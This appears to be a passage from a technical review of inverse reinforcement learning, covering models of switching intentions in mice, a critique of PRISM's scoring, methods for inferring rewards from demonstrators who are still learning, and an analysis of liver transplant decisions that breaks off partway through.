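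Longer memory takes more computation with this approach, because every sequence of recent places becomes a state. A mouse can only stay put or move to one of at most three neighbouring places, so at most 8,128 sequences of four places can occur. Without that limit, the maze's 127 places would give $127^2 = 16{,}129$ states for a memory of two places and about 260 million for four. Ke and colleagues fitted $L = 4$ in two to three hours on a graphics processor, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for $L = 2$. The number of states would grow much faster in an open arena, where each position has many neighbours.

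### A recurrent network in place of the chain

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, replaces both the Markov chain and the fixed memory with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. It comes from the same group as hierarchical inverse Q-learning and appeared in May 2026. After each step, the network outputs a weight $f_k$ for each intention. The expectation step combines these weights with the policies:

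$$w_{t,k} = \frac{f_{t,k}\; \pi_k(a_t|s_t)}{\sum_j f_{t,j}\; \pi_j(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The maximization step trains the network to predict $w$ and refits each intention's reward with the closed formula, weighting each step by $w$. The algorithm needs no forward and backward passes because the network carries all the memory. According to the paper, this reduces the operations per step from $K^2$ to $K$. The saving hardly matters with three intentions, since the expectation step in the maze takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round.

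A simulated "frustration" grid tests the memory. An agent heads for the far corner and counts the barriers it meets. After $c$ barriers, it gives up with probability $0.15c$, up to 0.9, and the count then resets to zero. A Markov chain can't represent such a count. In an example run, PRISM's inferred intention followed the count closely. PRISM also predicted held-out behaviour best, though only slightly better than the Markov version.

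The results for the recovered values are less clear-cut. For the "goal" policy, a single reward fitted to everything had the lowest error of the three methods, at 2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM and 2.51 for the Markov version, although the paper claims that PRISM had the lowest error under both policies. For the "abandon" policy, the error was 5.60 for PRISM, 6.12 for the Markov version and 6.74 for the single reward.

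The robot experiment uses BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. An image model turned each camera frame into a list of numbers, and clustering reduced the frames to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. Using four intentions and no labels, PRISM divided the recordings into stretches that the researchers recognized as approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. The boundaries looked consistent across different objects and rooms, but the researchers judged this by inspecting example recordings because nobody had labelled the true phases.

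### Scoring an action the network has already seen

On the maze, PRISM reports a score of −0.65 per action on held-out data, against −0.73 for SWIRL with $L = 2$. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the mouse's actual move. SWIRL's score is a proper likelihood because it comes from the forward pass, which predicts each move from what came before.

PRISM's network takes the current place and action as input, so the weights it outputs for a step depend on the action that the model is supposed to predict. The paper doesn't give the formula for its test score. If the score uses these weights in the natural way, as $\log \sum_k f_{t,k}\,\pi_k(a_t|s_t)$, it doesn't measure how well the model predicts actions.

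Suppose a mouse chooses left or right by a coin flip. A model whose probabilities for left and right add up to 1 can't score better than $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ on average. The food intention gives left a probability of 0.85, and the water intention gives right the same probability. A network that receives the mouse's choice as input can put all its weight on food when the choice is left and on water when it is right. It then scores $\log 0.85 = -0.16$ every time, and its "probabilities" for left and right add up to 1.7.

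The scores in PRISM's appendix look suspiciously like those of a network that learns nothing about goals and only sorts the possible actions into $K$ equally common groups, one per intention. Because such a network receives each action as input, it can always identify the right group, and its score exceeds that of a single reward by exactly $\log K$.

| Intentions | Maze: score | Gain over one | Robot: score | Gain over one | $\log K$ |
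|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | – | −2.52 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.76 | 0.11 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.22 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0.28 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 0.32 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0.35 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The robot gains follow $\log K$ almost exactly. Real goals could produce the same gains only if they required almost entirely different actions in the same state and the past nearly always revealed which goal was active. The gains are much smaller in the maze, where the researchers penalized sudden changes in the network's weights. This penalty, which they did not use for the robot, makes it harder to copy each action.

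PRISM's lead over SWIRL is only 0.08, so even a partial leak could account for it. Rescoring the network with the current place and the *previous* action as inputs would fix the problem. The paper mentions a preliminary variant whose switching rule used only the previous step's information and which had a "comparable" score, but gives no figures. Until someone publishes them, the comparison shouldn't count as evidence that PRISM predicts mice better. The maps and stretches it finds may still be useful, since a model can properly use the current action to explain a finished recording, though not to predict it.

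### How many intentions, and what to call them

The number of intentions is another choice that the scores don't determine. The selected trips of the thirsty mice gave two, and the long recordings of the same mice gave three. Selecting similar trips removed most of the wandering that "explore" would describe, so these results conflict less than they seem to. In the long recordings, SWIRL's score kept rising up to four intentions, but the fourth split "explore" into two similar parts, so Ke and colleagues kept three. PRISM's robot score was still rising at six, but its researchers stopped at four because the stretches became too short to name beyond that.

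Zhu and colleagues also had to choose the number of intentions, this time for nine mice that picked between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water at any time. The criterion allowed two or three intentions, and they chose three because the result made more biological sense. As with the clusters of drivers, this number isn't a count of the goals the mice had.

All these methods also assume that the mouse knows the maze. Researchers can read the effects of each move off a map, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that the mice were taking the shortest route to water within an hour. The robot data have no map, so PRISM has to estimate how image clusters follow one another, and about a quarter of the states in a recording appear only once. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning has a version that needs no map, which Zhu and colleagues used for the spouts, and SWIRL can also work with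 map-free methods.

"Explore" is the least reliable of the names that researchers give to the fitted rewards. Ashwood and colleagues use it for a map fitted to the mice that were not thirsty, in which home has a very low value and a place near home has a very high one. That map could equally be called "leave home". In SWIRL, the "explore" reward favours almost everywhere except the entrance. Under PRISM's "explore" intention, there is no clear destination and confidence in most moves is low. For the mice at the two spouts, "exploration" means switching sides from the previous choice, whether or not that choice gave water.

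An animal that explores prefers places it hasn't seen, or hasn't seen lately. None of the maze rewards can express this, because they depend on at most four visited places. A nearly uniform reward also predicts nearly random movement, so the steps assigned to an "explore" intention of that kind may just be the ones that the other intentions explain badly.

The same problem arises with people. In a public goods game, each player receives some money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 players. The researchers grouped players whose contributions followed a similar pattern over time, even if similar moves came in different rounds. They then used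 hierarchical inverse Q-learning to infer when the players in each group intended to cooperate or defect.

Hausladen and colleagues found the familiar steady cooperators and free riders, and also a group of "Switchers", 21.4 per cent of the players, who often reversed their intentions. Earlier studies had left between 18.5 and 32 per cent of players in categories such as "confused" or "other". Because a Switcher's defection is often brief, the team suggests that other players may do better to wait before retaliating.

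That advice depends only on the pattern of contributions, so it could be right whatever the cause, but the label implies a particular cause. A player who didn't understand the game and chose at random would also reverse often, and would appear to change intentions under a two-intention model. With about 17 decisions per person, it is hard to tell such a player from one whose intentions did change.

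### Can prediction decide between drift and switching?

Suppose many mice each make ten turns. Each mouse starts out seeking food, when it turns left with probability 0.85, and ends up seeking water, when it turns left with probability 0.15. If every mouse drifts, this probability falls in equal steps. If each mouse instead switches once, at a moment equally likely to be any of the nine gaps between turns, the share of left turns across the group falls in the same way. A method that estimates one shared course for all the mice will therefore estimate the same slope in both cases.

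This weakens the smooth curves from dynamic IRL as evidence of drift, and it means that smooth averages are not evidence against switching. Every mouse in Zhu and colleagues' model switches abruptly, but their plot of the "thirsty" intention, averaged over 200 trips, still declines gradually.

The two hypotheses differ only in how turns within a run are correlated. If a mouse's reward switches abruptly, an early right turn is a sign that the switch has already happened, so later turns are more likely to be right turns too. If all the mice's rewards drift along the same course, one turn doesn't help predict the next. Held-out prediction can detect this difference, but only with long runs, a separate course for each run, and scores that use only past data.

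None of the four papers makes that comparison. Dynamic IRL fits one course of weights for all runs, and neither the SWIRL paper nor the PRISM paper tests it on the long recordings. For the comparison, a drift model would need separate weights for each run and the same kind of reward as the switching model. Even then, a small difference in score would be weak evidence for either model, because a drift model with a large $\sigma$ can approximate jumps and a switching model with many intentions can approximate gradual change.

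Some of these researchers have published work supporting both views. Ashwood and Pillow, who built the drift model, also co-wrote a 2022 study which found that mice alternate between discrete strategies when making visual judgements. Zhu and colleagues cite that study against the drift model. Members of the SWIRL team later argued for continuous mixtures. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe behaviour as a changing blend of "motifs", shared patterns learned from how actions change the state.

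Their maze result can't settle the question, because they first used SWIRL to divide the recordings into water, home and exploration segments. Most of the motifs then served mainly one of the three. Their evidence for blending comes largely from mice filmed at 30 frames per second in an open space, where blended motifs matched human labels of the movements better than three rival methods did. Both findings could be right, since a mouse can sniff while it walks but can't head for the water port and the home cage at the same time.

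Evidence from outside the behaviour would help more than a further small gain in predictive accuracy. Ke and colleagues also fitted SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena while a sensor recorded dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. In two of the five intentions, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine, at 0.40 and 0.48. Researchers could also record dopamine from mice in the maze and check whether the signal changes abruptly at the inferred switches in the mouse's goal.

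## A demonstrator who is still learning

Ashwood and colleagues left out each mouse's earliest trips, when it was still learning the maze. Standard methods require this because they treat every choice as an expert's. But beginners also have goals, and how they correct themselves is evidence of what those goals are. If a mouse tries a dead end once and never returns, an observer learns something about that dead end that they couldn't learn from a practised mouse that never goes near it.

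The demonstrator's reward stays fixed while the policy improves. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduce the problem through Bob, who watches Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing her grandfather. Bob shares no language with either of them. The grandfather is no expert, and Alice stops practising once she can beat him. Bob wants to work out the aim of the game from her progress and then play better than both.

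### Undoing one step of improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements. It works out the $Q$ values of its current policy $\pi_1$ and then adopts the Boltzmann policy for those values:

$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q^{\pi_1}(s,a))}{Z(s)}.$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The $Q$ values are soft, which means that they include a bonus for randomness:

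$$Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s',a'}\Big[Q^{\pi_1}(s',a') - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi_1(a'|s')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action drawn from $\pi_1$.

The observer wants $r$. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi_2(a|s) - f(s)$, where $f(s) = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log Z(s)$. Substituting this for both $Q$ terms in the second equation and rearranging gives

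$$r(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma E_{s'}[f(s')] = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi_2(a|s) + \tfrac{\gamma}{\alpha}\, E_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big].$$

An observer who knows the two policies, the transition rule, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ can compute the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, because along a trajectory it adds $f(s_0) - \gamma f(s_1) + \gamma f(s_1) - \gamma^2 f(s_2) + \dots$, which sums to $f(s_0)$ whatever the agent does after the start.

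A single improvement therefore determines the reward up to one unknown number per state. On the nine-square grid that leaves nine unknowns, the difference between the 36 free numbers in a reward and the 27 in a policy. An expert with soft $Q$ values leaves the same number of unknowns. Its policy no longer changes, so the KL term is zero and the formula returns $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\pi$ as the reward. Under this learning rule, then, a learner reveals no more about the reward than an expert does, but the observer doesn't have to wait for the learner to become an expert.

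If the reward depends only on the state, the observer can also separate it from the shaping, up to a constant in a deterministic world. Jacq and colleagues checked the theory in a small grid where the observer knew both policies exactly. One improvement raised the learner's score from −19.7, the score of random movement, to 0.72. An observer trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible.

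### Learners that follow other rules

An observer normally sees trajectories, not policies, so the practical algorithm fits a policy to each batch of trajectories. It computes the right-hand side for each pair of neighbouring batches, then looks for one reward that fits all the computed values, with a separate shaping for each improvement.

Jacq and colleagues tested this in the same grid with batches of 1,000 steps and four kinds of learner. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with a temperature ($1/\alpha$) of 0.7, although the soft learners used 0.3.

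| How the learner improved | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| "Random improvements" | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer usually scored higher than the learner but stayed roughly one to two points below the optimum of 5.68. With Q-learning, in which the learner slightly adjusts its value estimates after each action, the observer scored slightly lower than the learner, though the difference is within the spread between runs. The test in the last row is easier than its name suggests, because the researchers made its policies by blending random movement with the optimal policy in growing proportions, so every update moved directly toward the optimal policy.

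Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated robots that learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher (an arm), 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, far worse than the first observed policy. The researchers suspect that the Hopper falls over so often early in training that the method wrongly infers that lying on the ground is rewarding.

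Imitation may account for part of the success. The fitted reward starts as the logarithm of a policy cloned from the last batch, because training from scratch got stuck. The observer's own policy also starts as a clone. The paper doesn't report how well the starting reward performs without the later fitting.

### Reading weights from changes in parameters

Soft improvement makes the learner better at every step, but people who are learning have setbacks. In their work on gradient-based learners, Ramponi and colleagues assume only that the learner changes its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that looks best locally, even if it overshoots. Write $J_t$ for the Jacobian of the feature totals, as at the dam, $w$ for the reward weights and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. The assumed rule is

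$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t J_t w.$$

Once the parameters stop moving, this reduces to the zero-gradient condition for converged experts. While they are moving, the observer can find $w$ by least squares from the changes $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$:

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2 J_t^\top J_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \eta_t J_t^\top \Delta_t.$$

Suppose a racing driver learning a new circuit adjusts two things, how hard to accelerate out of bends and how early to brake. The features are speed and safety. At first, accelerating harder changes the speed total at a rate of 2 and the safety total at a rate of −1, while the rates for braking earlier are −1 and 3. After one session the driver accelerates 0.3 harder and brakes 0.1 earlier. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights must satisfy

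$$2w_1 - w_2 = 3, \qquad -w_1 + 3w_2 = 1,$$

so $w = (2, 1)$, and speed matters twice as much as safety.

By the next session the rates have fallen to 1 and −1 for acceleration and −1 and 2 for braking. The weights predict changes of 0.1 and 0, but the observer's noisy estimate is 0.1 and 0.05. This session alone gives weights of 2.5 and 1.5. Least squares over both sessions gives 2.01 and 1.07, because the earlier session's larger effects give it more influence on the fit.

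The observer seldom knows the learning rates, so the full algorithm alternates between estimating the rates and the weights. Doubling every rate and halving every weight predicts the same changes, but this ambiguity is harmless because only the ratios between weights matter. The algorithm also clones a policy at each stage and estimates the Jacobian from trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues prove that extra trajectories per step can remove all the error these estimates introduce, but extra learning steps cannot. In their simulations, the error that extra learning steps could not remove was too small to matter.

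The method also depends on how the learner represents its own behaviour. Suppose the driver measures braking on a scale with units half the size. The same kind of gradient step then moves braking by only 0.025 on the observer's scale, and the observer infers weights of 1.85 for speed and 0.7 for safety. Speed now seems to matter 2.6 times as much as safety, although the driver's preferences haven't changed. An observer may know which parameters a computer program uses, but nobody knows this about a person. Ramponi and colleagues cite evidence that human learning resembles gradient ascent, but even a close resemblance would not show which scale a person uses.

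Their main grid test used the same kinds of learner as Jacq and colleagues, except that a policy-gradient learner replaced the "random improvements". The gradient method recovered a good reward from all four learners. The soft-improvement method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more steps than the gradient method on Q-learning and soft value iteration.

The gradient method produced useful rewards for both robots, Reacher and Hopper, though training on the Reacher reward was slow. The soft-improvement method failed on Hopper again. This comparison favours the gradient method, because the researchers gave it the distance moved since the last step and the size of the action as features for Hopper. Hopper's task is to move forward quickly, so these features left the method little to learn. The soft-improvement method had to learn a neural-network reward without such features.

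### Assuming only that later is better

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, do without a learning rule. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural-network reward $\hat r$ to give higher totals to the better ones. It models the probability that trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$ as

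$$\frac{\exp \sum_{s\in j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in j} \hat r(s)}.$$

If the predicted totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded ranking. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so the method compares thousands of short pieces cut from them. A constant reward is consistent with any optimal expert's behaviour, but it fits the ranking poorly because it gives either order of two equally long pieces a probability of 0.5. The method can infer the reward without a record of actions or a model of the dynamics.

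The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from a program that was still learning to play. They ranked the demonstrations by true score.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

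It beat the best demonstration in seven games, but a high score doesn't show that the reward is right. In Q*bert, the fitted reward was a poor predictor of the scores of better play. The trained player succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had done. In Pong, the fitted reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

When the demonstrator is still learning, the order in which it produced the demonstrations can replace the ranking. Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations from three simulated robots this way, assuming that later ones were better. On most of the tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking. Ramponi and colleagues later tested T-REX with demonstrations ranked by time, and it recovered a good reward for Hopper but not for Reacher.

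Sorting by time puts some pairs in the wrong order, since learners sometimes do worse on a later attempt. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15 per cent of pairs. The researchers made those errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, so T-REX may not tolerate demonstrations that are badly out of place. They also paid online workers to rank the Atari demonstrations. The workers ordered 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

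A learner that stops improving halfway through the record causes similar errors. In a quarter of all pairs, both demonstrations then come from the second half. A method that assumes later is better puts about half of those pairs in the wrong order, or roughly 12 per cent of the total. That is probably tolerable, because the misordered demonstrations are nearly equal in quality. A steady change unrelated to learning is more dangerous. If a mouse tires over a session, its later runs are slower, and the method can learn to reward slowness.

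### When a beginner reveals more than an expert

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives small examples in which a learner reveals more about their preferences than an expert does. Earlier work on such learners included bandit problems, in which a person chooses repeatedly among the same few options. In this paper, actions can also affect later states. The learner starts by valuing every action at zero, averages in the result of each attempt, and chooses by a Boltzmann policy. The observer knows how the learner updates and chooses, and can see what the learner experienced. For each candidate reward, the observer works out how that experience would have changed the learner's values, then checks how well the predicted choices match the real ones.

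In their simplest example, one action usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but sometimes the outcomes swap. Suppose a liked fruit is worth 1 and a disliked one −1, and $\alpha = 2$. An expert who knows that swaps happen 40 per cent of the time gains little by choosing carefully, and picks the better action only 69 per cent of the time. A beginner chooses at random first, but then repeats the action 88 per cent of the time if it gave a liked fruit, and switches 88 per cent of the time if it gave a disliked one.

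The preference is a yes-or-no question, so a full answer carries one bit of information. Two choices by the expert carry 0.20 bits and two by the beginner carry 0.47. If swaps never happen, the expert's choices carry 0.96 bits and the beginner's still carry 0.47. If swaps happen half the time, the expert's choices carry no information. The beginner reveals more in that case because they repeat the action that happened to give an apple, even though repeating it doesn't make another apple more likely. A beginner who understood that the two actions were equivalent would also reveal nothing.

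Giles and Chan also built a problem with four possible rewards that differed only by shaping, so an expert behaves identically under all four. When the demonstrator was a learner with $\alpha = 5$, the probability that the observer assigned to the true reward rose to 1 over 500 trajectories.

This is consistent with the derivation above, in which a learner never reveals the shaping, because the two learners use different learning rules. A soft-improving learner computes exact $Q$ values, and shaping shifts all of them within a state by the same amount. Giles and Chan's learner compares actions it has tried with actions still valued at zero, and shaping shifts only the values of the actions it has tried.

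The learner isn't always more informative than the expert. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner could be more informative at $\alpha = 2$, but the expert was more informative at $\alpha = 10$. In random problems with three to six states, each of the learner's trajectories carried less information than one from the expert, but 200 of them together carried more. Giles and Chan explain that the expert keeps answering one very informative question, while the learner answers many questions that are each less informative.

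### Mistaking a learner for an expert

They then gave the observer in the grid the wrong model. The observer initially gave each of the 25 rewards a probability of 4 per cent. When it assumed that a Q-learner was stationary, the true reward's probability had barely risen above 4 per cent after 181 trajectories. The result was about as bad when it assumed that a stationary agent was learning.

The early trajectories misled the observer most. As the learner's behaviour stabilised, it came to fit the assumption of stationarity. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. It also supports dropping the maze mice's first trips.

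Wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator learns mattered much less. The researchers varied a parameter $\lambda$, which sets how the learner credits an action for what follows. At 0, the learner relies on its current estimate of the next state's value, and at 1, it uses the rewards it later receives. When the learner's $\lambda$ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent. Observers with the largest mismatches did about as badly as those who assumed no learning, though they still gave the true reward a probability above 4 per cent.

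The 20 per cent probability on the correct reward is five times the starting value, but the other 80 per cent is still on wrong rewards. The observer also had the right $\alpha$, starting estimates and way of averaging experience. These results therefore support modelling a learning demonstrator as a learner even when one parameter is uncertain. The soft-improvement method's failure on a gradient learner suggests that not every learning model will work. All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated.

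### Policies that last for one trajectory

A learner that updates after every trajectory leaves only one trajectory from each policy, which is too little to clone that policy accurately. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, pool $B$ consecutive trajectories and clone a single policy from each bundle. They then fit a neural-network reward to the changes in the cloned parameters from one bundle to the next. Like Ramponi and colleagues, they assume that the learner updates its policy by gradient steps.

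A larger bundle gives more data but mixes policies that differ more. If successive policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in any state and each trajectory has $T$ steps, then with high probability the expected squared error of the cloned policy is at most

$$\frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} + \frac{4\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,(B-1) + 2\,(B-1)^2\epsilon^2,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. The first term shrinks as the bundle grows, and the other two increase. The formula shows the trade-off but gives little help in choosing $B$. In the experiments, $B$ was 15 and $\gamma$ was 0.999, so the second term is about 56,000 times $\epsilon$. This kind of squared error can never exceed 1, so the bound has no force unless successive policies differ by less than 0.00002.

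The method still worked in a seven-by-seven grid, with 5,000 episodes of 15 steps and a goal in the far corner. A new agent trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original. The first 750 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward, long before the learner had finished. Estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited.

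Sivakumar and colleagues also cloned the policies with networks that differed in size from the original, which had two layers and 16 hidden units. Using 8 or 24 units made no difference, but 32 units cut the new agent's earnings to 46.9, and a third layer cut them to 52.2. The driver's braking scale suggests why, since the same change in behaviour requires different parameter changes in a different network. The observer was also given the learning rate and the type of unit in the network, which would be unknown for an animal or a person.

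### A reward that jumps while the agent learns

All these methods treat the reward as fixed while the agent learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers agents that learn by gradient steps while the reward may change abruptly. The monograph's main application is working out what an adversary's radar is optimizing. The algorithm estimates $R(\theta)$, the expected reward an agent earns with parameters $\theta$, rather than a reward for each state, so it shows how good each radar setting is but not why.

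The observer sees a series of agents start from random settings and move towards better ones, but can't choose where they go. It keeps a moving point $x$. When an agent takes a step near $x$, the observer moves $x$ in the same direction. It largely ignores steps taken far away. It also adds noise to $x$, scaled so that in the long run the time $x$ spends at each setting is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(x))$, where $\beta$ depends on the step sizes. The logarithm of a histogram of these visits then gives $R$, up to scale and an added constant.

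To follow a changing reward, the observer keeps its step size constant. If the steps shrank over time, as they do in many estimation methods, new evidence would move the point less and less. Krishnamurthy presents a theorem, first proved in 2021, for a reward that jumps between a finite number of versions according to a Markov chain unknown to the observer. The result depends on how fast the reward jumps compared with the observer's steps:

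| Speed of the jumps | What the observer's point follows |
|---|---|
| Much slower than the algorithm | In effect, one fixed reward |
| About the same | The current reward, switching when it switches |
| Much faster | An average of the rewards, weighted by how often each applies |

When the speeds are similar, the point follows the current reward only in a limited sense. The reward governs which way the point tends to move, but the point may not have time to explore before the next jump. If it doesn't, the histogram mixes visits made under different rewards. Recovering each reward separately requires long stretches between jumps.

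The observer also needs a lot of data. In one of the monograph's examples, the reward is fixed and two numbers describe the whole policy, yet the observer used 50 gradient estimates in each of 100,000 iterations, or five million in all. A radar that adapts many times a second might supply that many, but the operators of the dam at Lake Como have made fewer than 30,000 daily decisions since 1946.

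## Liver transplants: tracing how doctors' priorities evolved

Hüyük and colleagues try to infer how an agent's beliefs about reward change over time, whereas observers of a learner usually want to know the reward it is working towards. A hospital auditor, for example, may want to know which patients the doctors favoured in 2001 and whether a new guideline changed that. The main application is 25 years of American decisions about who receives a donated liver.

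### One liver, several patients

They model these decisions as a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In a contextual bandit, it also sees some information about each option, called the context, before choosing, and its choice doesn't affect later contexts. The agent therefore doesn't need to plan ahead, but it must learn how rewards depend on the context, and it can sometimes learn more by choosing an option that doesn't look best.

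This suits organ allocation fairly well, because giving a liver to one patient today doesn't affect which donor organ arrives tomorrow. But it does affect the waiting list, since a patient whom the doctors pass over will probably still be there next week, and sicker. The model also can't represent a doctor who plans ahead by declining a liver in the hope of a better match later.

Let $x_t[a]$ be the list of features of patient $a$ when liver $t$ arrives, covering both the patient and the match with the organ. The expected reward of choosing that patient is $w^* \cdot x_t[a]$. The doctor doesn't know the true weights $w^*$ but has a belief about them, a normal distribution with mean $m_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. For each liver, the model doctor draws weights $w_t$ from this belief and then follows a Boltzmann policy:

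$$P(a_t = a) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, w_t \cdot x_t[a])}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha\, w_t \cdot x_t[b])}.$$

An unsure doctor draws quite different weights each time and so tries different kinds of patient. As the doctor's belief narrows, their choices become more consistent.

The observer sees the contexts and choices but not the rewards or beliefs. The inverse problem is to recover $w^*$ and the belief at every step.

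### Two models of how beliefs change

In the Bayesian version, the doctor updates the belief after each outcome $r_t$:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \Big(\Sigma_t^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\, x_t[a_t]\, x_t[a_t]^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad m_{t+1} = \Sigma_{t+1}\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1} m_t + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\, r_t\, x_t[a_t]\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. Suppose there is one feature, the doctor starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The doctor chooses a patient with a feature value of 1 and sees an outcome worth 2. The mean rises to 1 and the variance falls to 0.5. If a similar patient then has an outcome worth 4, the mean rises to 2 and the variance falls to 0.33.

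The first formula doesn't contain $r_t$, so an observer who knows the starting variance can calculate the later ones without seeing any outcomes. Only the means are hidden from the observer. If the doctor starts to favour patients with high values of the feature, the earlier outcomes were probably good.

The algorithm starts with guesses for $w^*$ and the doctor's initial belief, then fills in the hidden quantities by random sampling. Given a draw of the weights for every decision, the rewards follow a known normal distribution, so the algorithm can draw a full set of them. These rewards determine the belief at every step. For each decision, the algorithm then draws two candidate weightings from the belief at that step. It divides the probability of the recorded choice under the first candidate by its probability under the second, and keeps the first candidate with probability equal to this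 ratio, capped at 1. Otherwise it keeps the second. After 2,000 rounds of sampling, it discards the first half and adjusts $w^*$ and the initial belief to make the remaining samples more probable. It repeats the whole procedure 100 times.

The sampling step that compares two candidate weightings looks wrong as printed. Suppose the belief gives two weightings equal probability, and the recorded choice has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The better weighting should be selected 90 per cent of the time, but drawing two new candidates each round selects it only 72 per cent of the time. A standard sampler avoids this by comparing one new candidate with the weighting kept from the previous round. If the researchers' code follows the printed steps, their estimates respond too weakly to the recorded choices.

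The other version drops the outcomes and the learning rule. It assumes only that the mean weights follow a random walk,

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t \sim N(0, \Sigma_B),$$

much as the weights on the mice's goal maps did. The sampler alternates between drawing the whole path of means, given the weights behind each decision, and redrawing those weights, given the path. With the published settings, a weight typically moves by 0.007 per decision, or by about 0.16 over 500 decisions.

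The random-walk version doesn't estimate $w^*$ or assume that doctors' priorities change through learning. New evidence, a new regulation or a new head of department could all produce the same path of weights, so "belief" here means only the weights that best describe the doctors' choices at the time.

### The American record from 1995 to 2020

Hüyük and colleagues applied the random-walk version to data from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which manages transplants in the United States. Of the 308,912 patients in the data, 31,059 were adults with complete records who had received a liver from an adult donor. They drew 2,500 of these transplants at random, about 100 a year, and added two other patients from the waiting list to each. They then used the model to explain why the recipient was chosen over the other two.

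The eight features were age, blood-group mismatch, weight difference, dialysis, life support and three laboratory values. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes, and INR (the international normalized ratio) measures how slowly the blood clots. In 2002, the network began to rank patients by these three values, using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). Apart from a constant, the score is

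$$9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}).$$

Doubling a patient's INR adds 7.8 points, doubling creatinine adds 6.6 and doubling bilirubin adds 2.6.

The researchers measured a feature's importance as its share of the total size of the weights. INR and creatinine were the least important features in 2000. Both became much more important over the following years, lost some importance towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. The algorithm had no information about policy changes.

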